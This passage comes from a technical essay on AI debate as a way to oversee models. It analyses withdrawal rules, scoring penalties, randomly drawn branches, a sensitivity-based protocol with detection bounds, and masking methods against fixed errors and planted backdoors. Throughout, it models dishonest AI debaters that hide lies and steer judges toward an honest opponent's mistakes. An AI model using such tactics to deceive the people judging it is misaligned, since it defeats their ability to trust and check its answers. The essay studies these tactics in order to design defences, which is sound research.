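| Two | 0.001% | 0.5% |

Allowing the prover two withdrawals almost eliminates the challenger's advantage from full foresight. The tree contains about 11 mistakes on average, but they are spread over many branches, so the challenger rarely finds three on a single path. If the challenger could return to the top of the tree after each withdrawal, it could work through the mistakes one by one, and the prover would need 20 withdrawals to keep its losses to 0.5%. The calculation also assumes that the prover always recognises an exposed mistake and replaces it with a correct answer, and the rule doesn't help a prover that insists on its mistake.

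Letting debaters withdraw answers also lets a liar take back its own. In the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, the honest player won less often when the liar could change its label along the way. Withdrawals could also prevent a debate from ending. For debates between people, Barnes and colleagues suggested returning to an earlier round whenever a debater answered a question about that round in a way the opponent didn't expect. The debater would then commit to an answer, and both sides would replay the debate from that point. They relied on good faith, because a debater who expected to lose could keep sending the debate back.

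A cap on withdrawals stops stalling and is harder on a liar than on an honest prover. A true claim can still have sound support after the prover removes one false subclaim. When subclaims are joined by AND, a false claim always needs at least one false subclaim, so a liar who withdraws one must replace it with another. An honest prover, who rarely makes mistakes, therefore needs fewer withdrawals than a liar, who needs one every time the challenger catches it.

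The liar still benefits from the extra attempts. Suppose an honest challenger catches each false subclaim with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Without withdrawals, the liar wins 10% of debates. With two, it gets three attempts and wins

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

So a cap of two greatly improves completeness in the worked example but nearly triples the liar's chance of winning. The result could be worse if the challenger's blind spots stay the same from one attempt to the next, because the liar can use early attempts to search for them.

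### Putting a price on withdrawal

A developer could reduce the liar's advantage by deducting points for each withdrawal. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a loss is worth nothing, and each withdrawal takes 0.25 points from the winner's reward. With a cap of two, the liar's average reward falls from 0.27 to 0.21. An honest prover loses only about 0.01 points per debate against the challenger who recognises errors in the current round. A challenger with full foresight can still steer the honest prover into withdrawing at least one answer in almost every debate, which lowers the prover's reward by about 0.3 points but no longer decides the verdict.

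The rules of Barnes and colleagues allow a less damaging kind of withdrawal. In each round, both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims and then raise objections to the other's argument. A debater may concede an objection, which adds it to its own argument, or challenge it. A debater that concedes every objection can still win the round, because the judge decides whether the objection to the main claim improves on that claim. If the debater challenges one, the next round may be about that objection alone, and whoever wins that round wins the debate.

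An honest debater therefore has to recognise its mistake when it reads the objection. It may do so if the mistake was a slip, but it will probably defend a mistake it makes consistently. Conceding also puts the debater at a disadvantage, because the rules do not let it replace the lost claim in the same round. Barnes and colleagues acknowledged that they had not settled how the judge should interpret concessions. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning benefits from any objection with a greater than 10% chance of success, so the honest debater may have to deal with many weak objections.

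In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski proposes a scoring rule meant to make debaters concede when they are beaten. After each turn, if a debater appears to have refuted the previous argument, that debater gains one point and the opponent loses two. A debater who concedes loses no points. Points accumulate, and the debate may end after any turn.

The penalty has to be larger than the reward because a beaten debater might otherwise keep arguing in the hope of getting the last word. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, and the opponent refutes every false argument if it gets the chance. With a penalty of one point, a false reply earns an average of

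1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1

so it is better than conceding. With a penalty of two, it earns 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. An honest debater that has made a mistake also does best to admit it, and it loses two points instead of the whole debate.

In the discussion below the essay, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that the rule discourages liars from continuing but can also discourage an honest debater from objecting. Even if the second debater knows a sound refutation of the first debater's lie, objecting risks losing two points to gain one when the liar is likely to answer with another convincing falsehood. The second debater does better to concede whenever the chance of such an answer is above a half.

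Shah also argued that if every argument, honest or not, has a reply that would convince the judge, no scoring rule based on the judge's decisions can make honesty the only stable outcome. Demski accepted most of this. He concluded that the situation would have to be "pretty weird" for his special scoring to be useful, because if lies are hard enough to find that debate works at all, honest debaters probably don't need it. His rule penalizes a debater for being refuted, whereas a penalty for withdrawing an answer doesn't change the challenger's reward for a sound objection. Shah's criticism therefore doesn't apply directly to a withdrawal penalty, though a judge who accepts false refutations would undermine both.

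### Asking an independent copy

Asking a question again could help the judge distinguish slips from lies. Suppose the prover withdraws an answer, and the judge puts the original question to ten copies of the prover that have not seen the rest of the debate. If the answer was a slip, nearly all the copies should answer correctly. If it was part of a planned lie, most should repeat it. A liar could try to disguise its lies as slips by telling them in only a few copies, but then it would usually have told the truth where it needed a lie. The test fails for fixed mistakes, because honest copies repeat those too.

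The choice of which copies' answers to show the judge can also turn repetition against the honest debater. Barnes and colleagues let a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. This makes it hard for a liar to change the meaning of a claim later on. The questioner may ask about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If an honest debater slips on 10% of attempts, the chance that at least one of ten answers is wrong is

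1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

A majority vote over the same ten answers would almost certainly be right, so the judge should see all ten, or at least how many copies gave each answer. This would still expose a liar whose copies contradict one another.

A reader of their post proposed a stricter test, in which a debater asks a yes-or-no question about an earlier round and wins outright if the opponent and its partner answer differently. The reader also noticed that the debater could ask something so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that two honest players might well disagree. If each independently answers "yes" with probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If each errs once in a thousand times, this is about 0.2%. If their answers are no better than coin tosses, it is 50%, so a debater who finds one such question wins half the time.

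## Drawing the challenged branch at random

With repeated attempts and withdrawals, the opponent can still choose the branch. A developer could instead draw it at random, so that knowing where the honest prover's mistakes lie would no longer help anyone reach them. But an honest challenger also relies on choosing the branch to expose a lie.

### Targeted choice helps both kinds of challenger

Suppose each claim splits into 10 subclaims joined by AND, the debate runs for 4 rounds, and a liar defending a false claim makes only one false subclaim in each round. Then only one of the 10,000 possible end points is false. An honest challenger who can recognise the false subclaim picks it each time and always wins. If each branch is instead drawn at random with equal probability, the debate reaches the false end point once in 10,000 runs on average.

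Suppose an honest prover defends a true claim, but one in a thousand of its supporting subclaims is an honest mistake. As in the earlier worked example, it loses more than 99.99% of debates to a challenger with full foresight. If the branches are picked at random, it loses only 0.4% of debates, but that is still 40 times as often as the liar loses, so neither rule separates the two.

A compromise is to let the challenger choose with probability λ in each round and otherwise draw a branch uniformly. The challenger can then give any one branch a probability of at most λ + (1 − λ)/q. This is 1 − λ + λq times the probability under a uniform draw, so over d rounds the density ratio is at most

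K = (1 − λ + λq)^d

With λ = 0.1, this is 1.9⁴, or about 13 instead of 10,000. The table compares several values of λ. The last column adds up the bounds for the four rounds, and this total holds even against a challenger with a complete list of the prover's mistakes.

| λ | K after four rounds | Liar's losses to a challenger who recognises the false branch | Upper bound on the honest prover's losses |
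|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 0.13% | 2.5% |
| 0.25 | 112 | 1.1% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 915 | 9.2% | 100% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

The mixture limits a dishonest challenger's ability to steer the debate toward an honest prover's mistakes, but it reduces an honest challenger's chance of reaching a lie by a similar factor. Changing λ alone therefore does little to distinguish honest provers from dishonest ones.

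Barnes and Christiano describe a related rule that the OpenAI team tried in its debates between people. Each debater proposed a branch, and the debate followed one of the two at random. A dishonest challenger would then get its choice of branch in all four rounds in only one debate in 16. However, a dishonest debater could repeat the same question whenever it had control, so the debate might never reach a point that the judge could decide.

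The team responded with "recursion payments". After each round, both debaters stated whether they would give up a small part of their score to choose the next branch. If neither would, the debate ended. If only one would, that debater chose, and if both would, one of them, selected at random, chose. Losing points discourages a challenger who is only hoping to find a mistake by chance. It does not stop a dishonest challenger who recognises one, because the expected gain is much larger than the loss.

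Barnes and Christiano concluded that we may be able to trust an argument only if we could find its flaws by "recursing randomly". Such an argument is either small or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. Li and colleagues defined a numerical measure of this robustness and built a protocol around it.

### Measuring how well a lie can hide

For a given aggregator and the prover's q answers, a sensitive block is a set of answers that changes the aggregator's output when all of them are reversed. If the aggregator is AND and all q answers are "true", each answer is a sensitive block by itself. If the aggregator is a majority vote and the margin is wide, a sensitive block must contain many answers.

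Fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the solution to a linear program, which is a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under linear constraints. The program gives each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least zero and maximises the total:

ρ = max Σ w_B

For every subclaim, the weights of the blocks containing it must add up to at most 1. A liar can pick block B with probability w_B/ρ and answer falsely on exactly the subclaims in B. These lies always change the output, but each answer is false with probability at most 1/ρ, so a larger ρ lets the liar lie less often on any one subclaim.

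The dual program describes the challenger's side. It gives each subclaim i a weight t_i of at least zero and minimises the total, under the constraint that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The challenger then draws subclaim i with probability

p_i = t_i / Σ t_j

Since every sensitive block has weight at least 1, the draw lands in any given block with probability at least 1/Σ t_j.

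No plan for hiding lies can have a larger total than a plan for finding them, because

Σ w_B ≤ Σ_B w_B Σ_{i in B} t_i = Σ_i t_i Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ Σ t_i

The first step uses the constraint on the t_i, the second swaps the order of summation, and the third uses the constraint on the w_B. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013), in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, use linear programming duality to show that the best plans have equal totals. The best draw therefore hits the liar's block with probability at least 1/ρ, and no draw guarantees a higher probability.

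Aaronson's *Quantum Certificate Complexity* describes essentially the same contest as a game. A checker holds a claimed list of answers and picks one position to check. An opponent picks the true list from among those that would change the output. The checker wins if the two lists differ at the chosen position. The checker's best strategy is a random draw that works against every choice by the opponent, so publishing the probabilities in advance doesn't help a liar avoid the check.

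Consider again the claim that most of 99 papers support a conclusion, with a prover who counts 66 in favour. The claim is false only if at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of the 66 positive answers must be false. The challenger gives each of those 66 answers a weight of 1/17 and ignores the 33 negative ones. Every sensitive block then has weight at least 1, and the total is

ρ = 66/17 ≈ 3.88

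Li and colleagues give the value as 4, which is the limit as the number of papers grows with two-thirds in favour. The challenger can't do better than 66/17, because a liar can choose the 17 false answers uniformly at random from the 66, so that each answer is false with probability 17/66.

"Fractional" means that blocks may overlap and carry partial weights. Ordinary block sensitivity counts only blocks that do not overlap, and at most three such blocks of 17 fit into 66. That count would suggest a one-in-three chance of finding a lie, but no draw can guarantee a chance that high. A checker who wants certainty, by contrast, has to confirm 50 of the positive answers.

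The wider the margin the prover claims, the more lies it needs if the claim is false:

| Papers claimed in favour, out of 99 | Lies needed | ρ | Chance of following lies through four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.000016% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.45 | 0.11% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.88 | 0.44% |
| 90 | 41 | 2.20 | 4.3% |
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 6.5% |

When the prover defends an AND claim as true, ρ equals the width q, since one hidden lie among the subclaims is enough to make the claim false. For an OR claim defended as true, ρ is 1. An OR claim needs only one true subclaim, so if it is false, every subclaim the prover has marked as true must be a lie, and the challenger can check any of them.

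### How the protocol works

Before the debate, the parties agree on a maximum value for ρ, written here as ρ_max. Each round has three steps:

1. The prover splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers all of them. It loses immediately if the aggregator does not return the answer it is defending.
2. The challenger solves the dual program for these answers. If ρ is greater than ρ_max, the prover loses.
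3. The challenger draws a subclaim with the probabilities p_i. The debate continues on that subclaim, and the prover must defend the answer it has just given.

After d rounds, the judge decides the remaining subclaim. The prover wins if its answer matches the judge's.

The sensitivity check in step 2 rejects a claim that rests on 50 papers out of 99, even if all 50 are sound. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural when people have to make uncertain judgements about each piece of evidence. They argue that we should be suspicious of a conclusion that any one of those judgements could overturn.

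The check also blocks the liar's argument that a product of two large primes is prime because none of many intervals contains a factor. The intervals are joined by AND, so splitting the possible factors into ten intervals gives a ρ of 10. If ρ_max is 4, the prover can use at most four intervals per round. After four rounds there are at most 256 intervals, each still far too large for the judge to search.

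The same rule rejects an honest argument that joins ten true subclaims with AND. This could exclude many useful arguments, since Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. An honest prover must find a decomposition that is both correct and stable. If it can't, it loses a debate about a true claim without having made a mistake.

### Why a lie has a minimum chance of being found

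Suppose the prover is defending a false answer to the current claim, and let B be the set of its false answers to the subclaims. B can't be empty, because if all the prover's answers to the subclaims were correct, the aggregator would return the correct answer to the claim, and the prover would fail the consistency check.

Reversing the answers in B makes all the answers correct, so the aggregator returns the correct answer instead of the prover's. B is therefore a sensitive block, and the weights in it add up to at least 1. Since the prover has passed the sensitivity check, the total weight is at most ρ_max. The draw lands on a false answer with probability at least

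1/ρ_max

If it does, the prover has to defend a false answer in the next round, and the same argument applies again. After d rounds, the debate has followed false answers all the way to the judge with probability at least

ρ_max^(−d)

A prover that fails one of the checks loses sooner, which can only raise this detection probability. The probability is therefore a lower limit for each false claim, not just an average over many claims, and it holds however much computing power the prover has.

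Repeating the debate makes detection more likely. If ρ is 66/17 in each of four rounds, one run exposes the liar with probability 0.44%, and about 680 runs expose it at least once with probability 95%. Each run ends with one question for the judge, whereas the full tree has 99⁴, or about 96 million, end points. With an AND of width 10 in each of four rounds, random draws would need about 30,000 runs to reach the same 95%, which is three times the number of end points in that tree.

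As Li and colleagues point out, the challenger only has to understand the argument's structure well enough to compute the weights, without knowing which answers are false. Recognising a flawed subclaim, as the 2018 protocol requires, could take much more computation than writing it.

### No protocol can do much better without knowing more about the judge

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of questions the judge must answer. They consider a checker that sees the whole tree, can talk to the prover and has an honest challenger's help. The checker can choose each question based on earlier answers. Its only restriction is that it must ask for answers to learn about human judgement at the end points.

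Suppose that ρ is the smallest fractional block sensitivity at any split in the tree, and that the checker asks at most m questions. The theorem shows that some other set of answers at the end points reverses the top-level answer, while changing the checker's probability of accepting the claim by at most

m ρ^(−d)

The proof starts from the liar's best plan for a single split. The plan's blocks receive, on average, at most 1/ρ of the checker's attention, no matter how the checker divides it among the subclaims. At least one sensitive block therefore receives at most 1/ρ.

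The proof picks such a block of subclaims at the top of the tree. Beneath each subclaim in the block, it picks another block that receives at most 1/ρ of the checker's attention to that branch, and so on down to the end points. These choices leave a set of end points that receives at most ρ^(−d) of the checker's attention. Reversing the answers there changes the answer at every level above, including the top. Unless one of the checker's m questions falls in this set, the checker sees the same answers with or without the reversal.

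A checker that must be right 99% of the time, whichever set of answers is true, needs at least 0.98ρ^d questions. In the example with 66 papers in favour, that is about 223. The protocol uses one question per run and needs about 1,040 runs to expose a false claim with probability 99%, which is less than five times this minimum.

The theorem assumes that every end point has a different question, because one answer could otherwise settle many of them. The growth from ρ to ρ^d also reflects an earlier result. Gilmer and colleagues showed that when one function takes its inputs from copies of another, the combined fractional value is at most the product of the two functions' fractional values, and equals it under fairly general conditions. Ordinary block sensitivity can exceed this limit. One function with six inputs has a block sensitivity of 4, but when it is repeatedly combined with itself,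 the value eventually grows by a factor of about 4.5 per level.

Li and colleagues suggest two ways a protocol might beat the lower bound. It could use more information about human judgement than the answers themselves, but they think this would essentially require someone to "read the code" behind human judgement. Or it could use the challenger's ability to solve the same problems as the prover. The second approach might bring back targeted choice and its danger to an honest prover that makes mistakes.

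### Letting the judge make the draw

The completeness theorem of Li and colleagues holds for every challenger, including one that ignores the prescribed probabilities and picks whatever subclaim it likes. But it doesn't protect a prover that makes mistakes, because a dishonest challenger that recognises an error can choose it deliberately and pretend to have drawn it at random.

The judge could draw the branch instead. The soundness proof uses only the weights, which anyone can calculate from the aggregator and the prover's answers, so it holds no matter who draws. The completeness theorem also still applies, because it covers every way of picking the branch. Alternatively, the debaters could draw the branch together by adding random numbers, as they do in doubly-efficient debate.

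Li and colleagues do not calculate how an imperfect prover would fare under either arrangement. The following example applies their rules to one, under these assumptions:

1. The debate lasts four rounds. In each round, a true claim has 99 subclaims, 66 of them true, and the aggregator is a majority vote.
2. The honest prover gets each answer wrong independently with probability 0.0001. It loses if the debate reaches a false subclaim that it has marked as true.
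3. A liar defends a false claim and marks 66 subclaims as true in each round. It tells as few lies as possible.
4. An honest challenger can't tell which of the liar's answers are false, so it follows the prescribed draw. A dishonest challenger recognises the honest prover's errors in the current round.

The liar loses with probability (17/66)⁴, or about 0.44%. The honest prover's losses depend on who picks the subclaim. If the dishonest challenger can pick any subclaim marked as true, it wins whenever the prover has marked one of the 33 false subclaims as true in any round. The probability is roughly

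4 × 33 × 0.0001 ≈ 1.3%

If the judge makes the draw, each such mistake has only about a one-in-66 chance of coming up:

4 × 33 × 0.0001 / 66 = 0.02%

| Who picks the subclaim | Honest prover loses | Liar loses |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger | 1.3% | 0.44% |
| The judge | 0.02% | 0.44% |

When the challenger picks the branch to challenge, the honest prover loses three times as often as the liar, so a higher loss rate would be evidence of honesty. The liar loses about 22 times as often as the honest prover when the judge draws the branch at random instead.

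The challenger would have an even larger advantage if it could also pick a true subclaim that the prover had marked as false. The honest prover would then lose about 3.9% of runs. A challenger with full foresight would win almost every run, because the branches marked as true contain about 960 false subclaims on average. When the judge draws the branch at random, the honest prover still loses only 0.02% of runs, whatever the challenger knows.

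The judge's random draw is a disadvantage for an honest challenger that can recognise lies. Such a challenger could expose the liar in every run if it chose the branches itself, but under the draw it succeeds only when a lie happens to be drawn. Letting the challenger choose in one round out of ten would raise the detection probability from 0.44% to 1.2%. But a dishonest challenger that recognised errors in the current round could then win 0.15% of runs against an honest prover, and the bound for one with full foresight would rise to 18%. With 66 subclaims to choose from, even an occasional free choice makes some branches much more likely to be challenged. The judge's draw is therefore most useful when honest challengers struggle to locate lies and dishonest ones may know the prover's mistakes.

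### Checking without a second debater

If the judge makes the draw and solves the linear program, the challenger has nothing to do in this protocol. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) develop single-prover proof systems for related problems. They object that debate needs two equally able models, at least one of them honest.

These proof systems cover computations that query an oracle, which might represent human judgement or a large database. One set of results assumes that the output stays the same whenever at most a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong, so the verifier can check a sample of the answers instead of all of them. The prover must also show that it asked the right questions, which is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers.

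Chen and colleagues also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such system can work for every computation. If the output depends on every answer being correct, the verifier may have to check them all. An AND of many subclaims creates the same obstacle in debate. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could make some tasks more robust by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer of several people.

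Spot checks can be much less effective when they treat all answers equally. In the example with 99 papers, a uniform draw over all of them finds one of the 17 lies with probability 17.2%, while the weighted draw, which ignores the negative answers, finds one with probability 25.8%. Over four rounds, using the uniform draw instead of the weighted one lowers the detection probability from 0.44% to 0.087%. It also raises the honest prover's losses from 0.02% to 0.04%, because the draw can also land on a true subclaim that the prover has marked as false. The weighted draw does better on both measures because it concentrates on answers that would have to include lies if the claim were false.

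### Keeping honest losses below the detection probability

Repeated runs can separate an honest prover from a liar only if the honest prover's chance of losing a run is well below the chance of catching the liar in one. If those chances are 0.02% and 0.44%, a developer could run the debate 2,000 times and reject the claim after three or more losses. If the runs were independent, this rule would reject about 0.8% of true claims and accept about 0.7% of false ones. Rejecting after a single loss would reject about a third of true claims.

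The runs are less independent if the honest prover repeats the same mistakes in every run. In about 0.33% of debates, it marks a false subclaim as true in the very first round. If it repeats the same decomposition and answers every time, each run has about a 1.5% chance of landing on that subclaim. The prover then loses more than three times as often as the liar, so adding runs makes its rejection more certain. Mistakes further down do less harm because each run is much less likely to reach them. Counting mistakes at every level, the 2,000-run test would reject a little over 1% of true claims.

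The sensitivity check can also punish honest mistakes. If the prover marks one of the 66 true subclaims as false, its count drops to 65, which gives

ρ = 65/16 ≈ 4.06

With ρ_max set to exactly 4, the check would make the prover lose immediately in about 2.6% of runs, far more often than it would lose through the draw. Raising ρ_max to 4.1 is worthwhile because it cuts losses from the check to less than 0.01% of runs, since the prover would have to make two such mistakes in one round. The change lowers the detection probability slightly, from 0.44% to 0.37%, because a liar may now claim only 65 subclaims and tell 16 lies.

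The judge's mistakes also reduce this margin. Even with a perfect draw, if the judge wrongly rejects a true subclaim at the end of 1% of runs, the honest prover's loss rate is more than twice the rate at which the protocol is guaranteed to expose a liar. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming the judge's answers are correct.

Longer debates are a more basic difficulty. The detection probability shrinks by a factor of ρ with each additional round, while the honest prover gains another chance to make a mistake. For the same 99-way majority vote and an error rate of 0.0001, the judge's draw gives:

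| Rounds | Detection probability | Honest prover's losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.44% | 0.02% |
| 6 | 0.029% | 0.03% |
| 8 | 0.0019% | 0.04% |

By six rounds, the honest prover loses about as often as the liar, and by eight it loses about 20 times as often. In this example, the two loss rates are equal when

ε = 2 / (d ρ^d)

For eight rounds, this is about one error in 200,000 answers, and the honest prover must be considerably more accurate than that for the results to be useful. Choosing the branch at random prevents the opponent from steering the debate toward the honest prover's mistakes, but in a deep debate the honest prover still needs an extremely low error rate unless ρ is close to 1.

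## Structure that protects every question

A random draw stops the opponent from choosing the branch, but a dishonest prover can still write subclaims as unusual as it likes. For some kinds of question, an honest debater can defend itself by answering only random questions and working out the answer to the opponent's question from those.

### Masking a question

Suppose f is a linear function, so that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), and a program P computes f correctly on all but a share ε of inputs. All sums wrap around at some fixed number, like hours on a clock. To find f(x), we pick r uniformly at random and calculate

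P(x + r) − P(r)

If both answers are right, P(x + r) − P(r) equals f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x). Since r is equally likely to be any input, so is x + r, whatever x is. Each answer is therefore wrong with probability ε, and the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2ε. This holds for every x, including the inputs that P itself gets wrong.

For example, suppose a debater multiplies numbers from 0 to 999 by 37 and reports the last three digits. The debater is right about every number except 617, so ε is 0.001, but an opponent who always asks about 617 gets a wrong answer every time. To mask the question, the debater draws a random number, say 250, adds it to 617 to get 867, and works out 37 × 867 = 32,079 and 37 × 250 = 9,250. The last three digits are 079 and 250. Subtracting gives −171, and adding 1,000 to bring the result back into range gives 829, which matches the last three digits of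 37 × 617 = 22,829. The method fails only if the random number is 0 or 617, because one of the two products is then 37 × 617 itself. This happens 0.2% of the time.

Each masked question is uniformly distributed, so K, the bound on the density ratio, is 1 even though the opponent chose x freely. A subclaim that the reference distribution would almost never produce turns into two ordinary random questions. Voting also starts to work against fixed mistakes, because each attempt uses a new r and therefore new questions. With ε at 0.001, the majority of three attempts is wrong at most about 1.2 times in 100,000, and the majority of five is wrong less than once in 10 million.

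The debater has to do the masking without error. In this example it only needs to add and subtract, which is easier than multiplying. Masking would not help the debater described earlier, which fails whenever it adds something to 617, because masking 617 means adding r to it.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld introduced self-correcting programs of this kind in work published in 1993. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) explains that the corrector only has to run P, not look inside it. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes how the three paired the corrector with a self-tester, which first establishes that P is accurate enough to correct. For linear functions, the tester draws random pairs and checks whether P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y). If this fails for only 0.1% of pairs, P must agree with some linear function on at least 99.8% of inputs. That function could be the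 wrong one, since a program that multiplies by 38 passes every time. The tester therefore also checks, at random values of x, that P(x + 1) − P(x) = 37. Neither check needs an answer key, which a developer measuring a debater's error rate usually lacks.

### Polynomials and the permanent

Richard Lipton extended the method to polynomials in 1991. Suppose f is a polynomial of degree k in any number of variables, over a finite field, which is a finite number system that allows division. We pick a random direction r and ask about points on the line through x:

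x + r, x + 2r, …, x + (k + 1)r

Along this line, f is a polynomial of degree at most k in a single variable, so k + 1 correct values determine it everywhere, including at x. For degree 2, the formula is

f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r)

Each point on its own is uniformly random, so the result is wrong with probability at most (k + 1)ε.

The best-known application is the permanent of a square matrix. It is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs, and most researchers believe no efficient algorithm computes it. The permanent of an n × n matrix is a polynomial of degree n in the entries. For a 20 × 20 matrix, masking takes 21 questions, and an error rate of 0.001 on random matrices becomes at most 2.1% on any matrix the opponent picks. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, the bound exceeds 100%, so it is useless.

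Asking more questions than necessary removes this dependence on size. Given values at 3k + 1 points, standard methods from error-correcting codes recover the polynomial as long as no more than k values are wrong. The expected number of wrong values is (3k + 1)ε, so by Markov's inequality the chance of more than k is at most

(3k + 1)ε / (k + 1) < 3ε

For ε = 0.001, this is less than 0.3% for a matrix of any size, provided the field has more than 3k + 1 elements. Raising the degree increases the debater's work but not its error rate.

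### Why SAT probably can't be masked

An honest debater would gain a lot from a similar method for SAT, since every problem in NP translates into it. Feigenbaum and Fortnow gave strong evidence in 1993 that no simple version exists. Suppose we could turn any formula x into a batch of random formulas, all chosen at once, each with a distribution that does not depend on x, whose answers together settle x. A powerful prover could then convince a verifier with little computing power that x is unsatisfiable:

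1. The verifier masks x many times and sends the prover all the random formulas.
2. The prover marks each one as satisfiable or not, and gives satisfying values for those it marks as satisfiable. It can't fake these values, so it can lie only by marking a satisfiable formula as unsatisfiable.
3. The verifier starts with one extra fact, the share of such random formulas that are satisfiable. If the prover marks noticeably fewer, the verifier rejects.
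4. The prover can therefore tell few lies, most of the masked batches contain none, and the majority of them give the right answer for x.

Unsatisfiable formulas would then have short, checkable proofs of a kind that would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard problem classes built on top of NP. Most researchers believe these classes are all different.

Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) review this result in *Average-Case Complexity*, along with their own extension of it, which allows the random formulas to follow any distribution. Neither result rules out a method that chooses each question after seeing earlier answers, or one that uses the code of the program it corrects. Gutfreund and colleagues' procedure uses an algorithm's code to find its mistakes, but does not correct them.

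Most claims in a debate about software or research don't have a known algebraic structure. *Learning Randomized Reductions* presents software that searches for such structure. It runs a program on random values, fits candidate equations by regression and formally verifies the results. One version also uses language models to propose which related inputs to query. This could extend masking to more mathematical functions, but not to questions such as whether a contract clause is enforceable.

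*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) uses masking against backdoors, which are wrong answers that someone has deliberately planted in a trained model. This is a severe version of the honest debater's problem, because the mistakes are fixed and the attacker knows where they are. The paper constructs procedures that neutralize a backdoor without detecting it, provided that the correct labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial. The model itself needs no such structure. The paper describes these results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work for real models.

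### Random paraphrase

A language model can't add a random number to a question about a date library, but it can reword the question at random. Suppose a share w of a question's wordings lead the debater to a wrong answer. If the debater always rewords the question before answering, and the new wording doesn't depend on the old one, the debater's chance of error is w whichever wording the opponent chose, though the opponent can still choose the question.

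Random rewording can help one debater and not another, even if both have an error rate of 0.1%. Suppose the first debater gets one wording in a thousand wrong for every question. An opponent who searches for bad wordings beats it every time, but randomly rewording each question brings its error rate back to 0.1% on every question. If the second gets one question in a thousand wrong under every wording, rewording doesn't help.

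Recent experiments suggest that real models make both kinds of mistake. Angell and colleagues found that models were sensitive to wording, which suggests that paraphrase would remove some failures. But the models that Jin and colleagues tested usually repeated their wrong answers when they started over. Neither group measured w for an honest debater. Measuring it would take many rewordings of questions with known answers.

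Rewording also introduces errors. If paraphrasing changes the meaning of 1% of technical subclaims, it adds ten times as many mistakes as an ε of 0.001. Voting over several paraphrases reduces these errors unless the paraphraser tends to make the same change each time. An opponent who learns which distinctions the paraphraser blurs can write subclaims that depend on those distinctions.

### Adding noise

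Randomised smoothing, developed mainly for image classifiers, comes with a proven guarantee. It adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how far an attacker must alter the input to change that answer. With two possible answers and normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, if one answer comes up with probability p, no alteration smaller than

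σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For p = 0.99, the limit is 2.33σ.

Smoothing guarantees that an answer is stable, not that it is true. A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable, and if the debater is wrong throughout a neighbourhood, smoothing certifies the wrong answer. In the linear example, the mask r spreads the question evenly over all inputs, so neither question on its own contains any information about x. Smoothing's noise leaves the question close to the one the opponent chose, so an opponent can defeat smoothing by choosing a question in the middle of a large enough region of mistakes.

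One version for text hides a random selection of words before each attempt. Suppose each copy of an n-word question keeps m words. If the opponent alters one word, only a share m/n of the copies contain it, so the alteration can't change the answers to more than that share. The majority answer is safe if

p − m/n > 1/2

The copies must therefore hide more than half the words to give any guarantee, even against a single altered word. If a 40-word subclaim keeps ten words, the model has to give the same answer on more than 75% of the copies. Few technical claims would make sense with three-quarters of their words missing. A single word such as "not" can also reverse the truth of a claim. If the certificate covers both versions, the debater gives the same answer to both and must be wrong about one.

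### A distribution that exposes every mistake

Masking converts the opponent's questions to a distribution on which the debater does well. A developer might instead look for a distribution so demanding that a low enough error rate under it rules out mistakes everywhere. Building on work by Leonid Levin, Li and Vitányi described one in 1992, the universal distribution. It gives a question x a probability of roughly

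2^(−L(x))

where L(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. Questions with short descriptions are likely under this distribution, however seldom anyone asks them.

Bogdanov and Trevisan present a proof that a sufficiently low error rate under this distribution means no mistakes at all on long questions. Suppose an algorithm gets at least one n-bit question wrong, and take the first such question in alphabetical order. A short program can print it by going through the n-bit questions in order, comparing the algorithm's answer with the correct one and stopping at the first difference. Apart from a fixed part, the program only needs to store the number n, which takes about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits. The question therefore has a probability of at least

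c / (n (log₂ n)²)

for some constant c. For large n this is more than 1/n³, so if the algorithm's error rate on n-bit questions is below 1/n³, it can't have made the mistake. Li and Vitányi applied the same reasoning to running time. A short program can find the slowest input, so under this distribution an algorithm's average running time is as bad as its worst case, up to a constant factor.

A low average error rate does not protect an honest debater against an opponent who searches for mistakes. A simple procedure that finds a question the debater gets wrong is also a short description of that question. Ordinary test distributions give no extra weight to questions with short descriptions, but the universal distribution does.

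The theorem doesn't give a developer a usable test. The fixed part of the program includes the algorithm itself, which for a language model could be billions of bits. That would make c so small that the result would apply only to extremely long questions. The proof also assumes that some program, however slow, computes the correct answers.

Developers also can't draw test questions from the universal distribution. If a sampler always finished, another program could use it to calculate the probability of every n-bit question and print the least likely one, whose probability is at most 2^(−n). But that program would be a short description of the question, so the question's probability would have to be higher, which is a contradiction. Developers could run random programs and use whatever they print, but some would never stop, and no general method can tell which. A time limit would exclude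 questions that take longer to produce.

### Letting the opponent overwrite some answers

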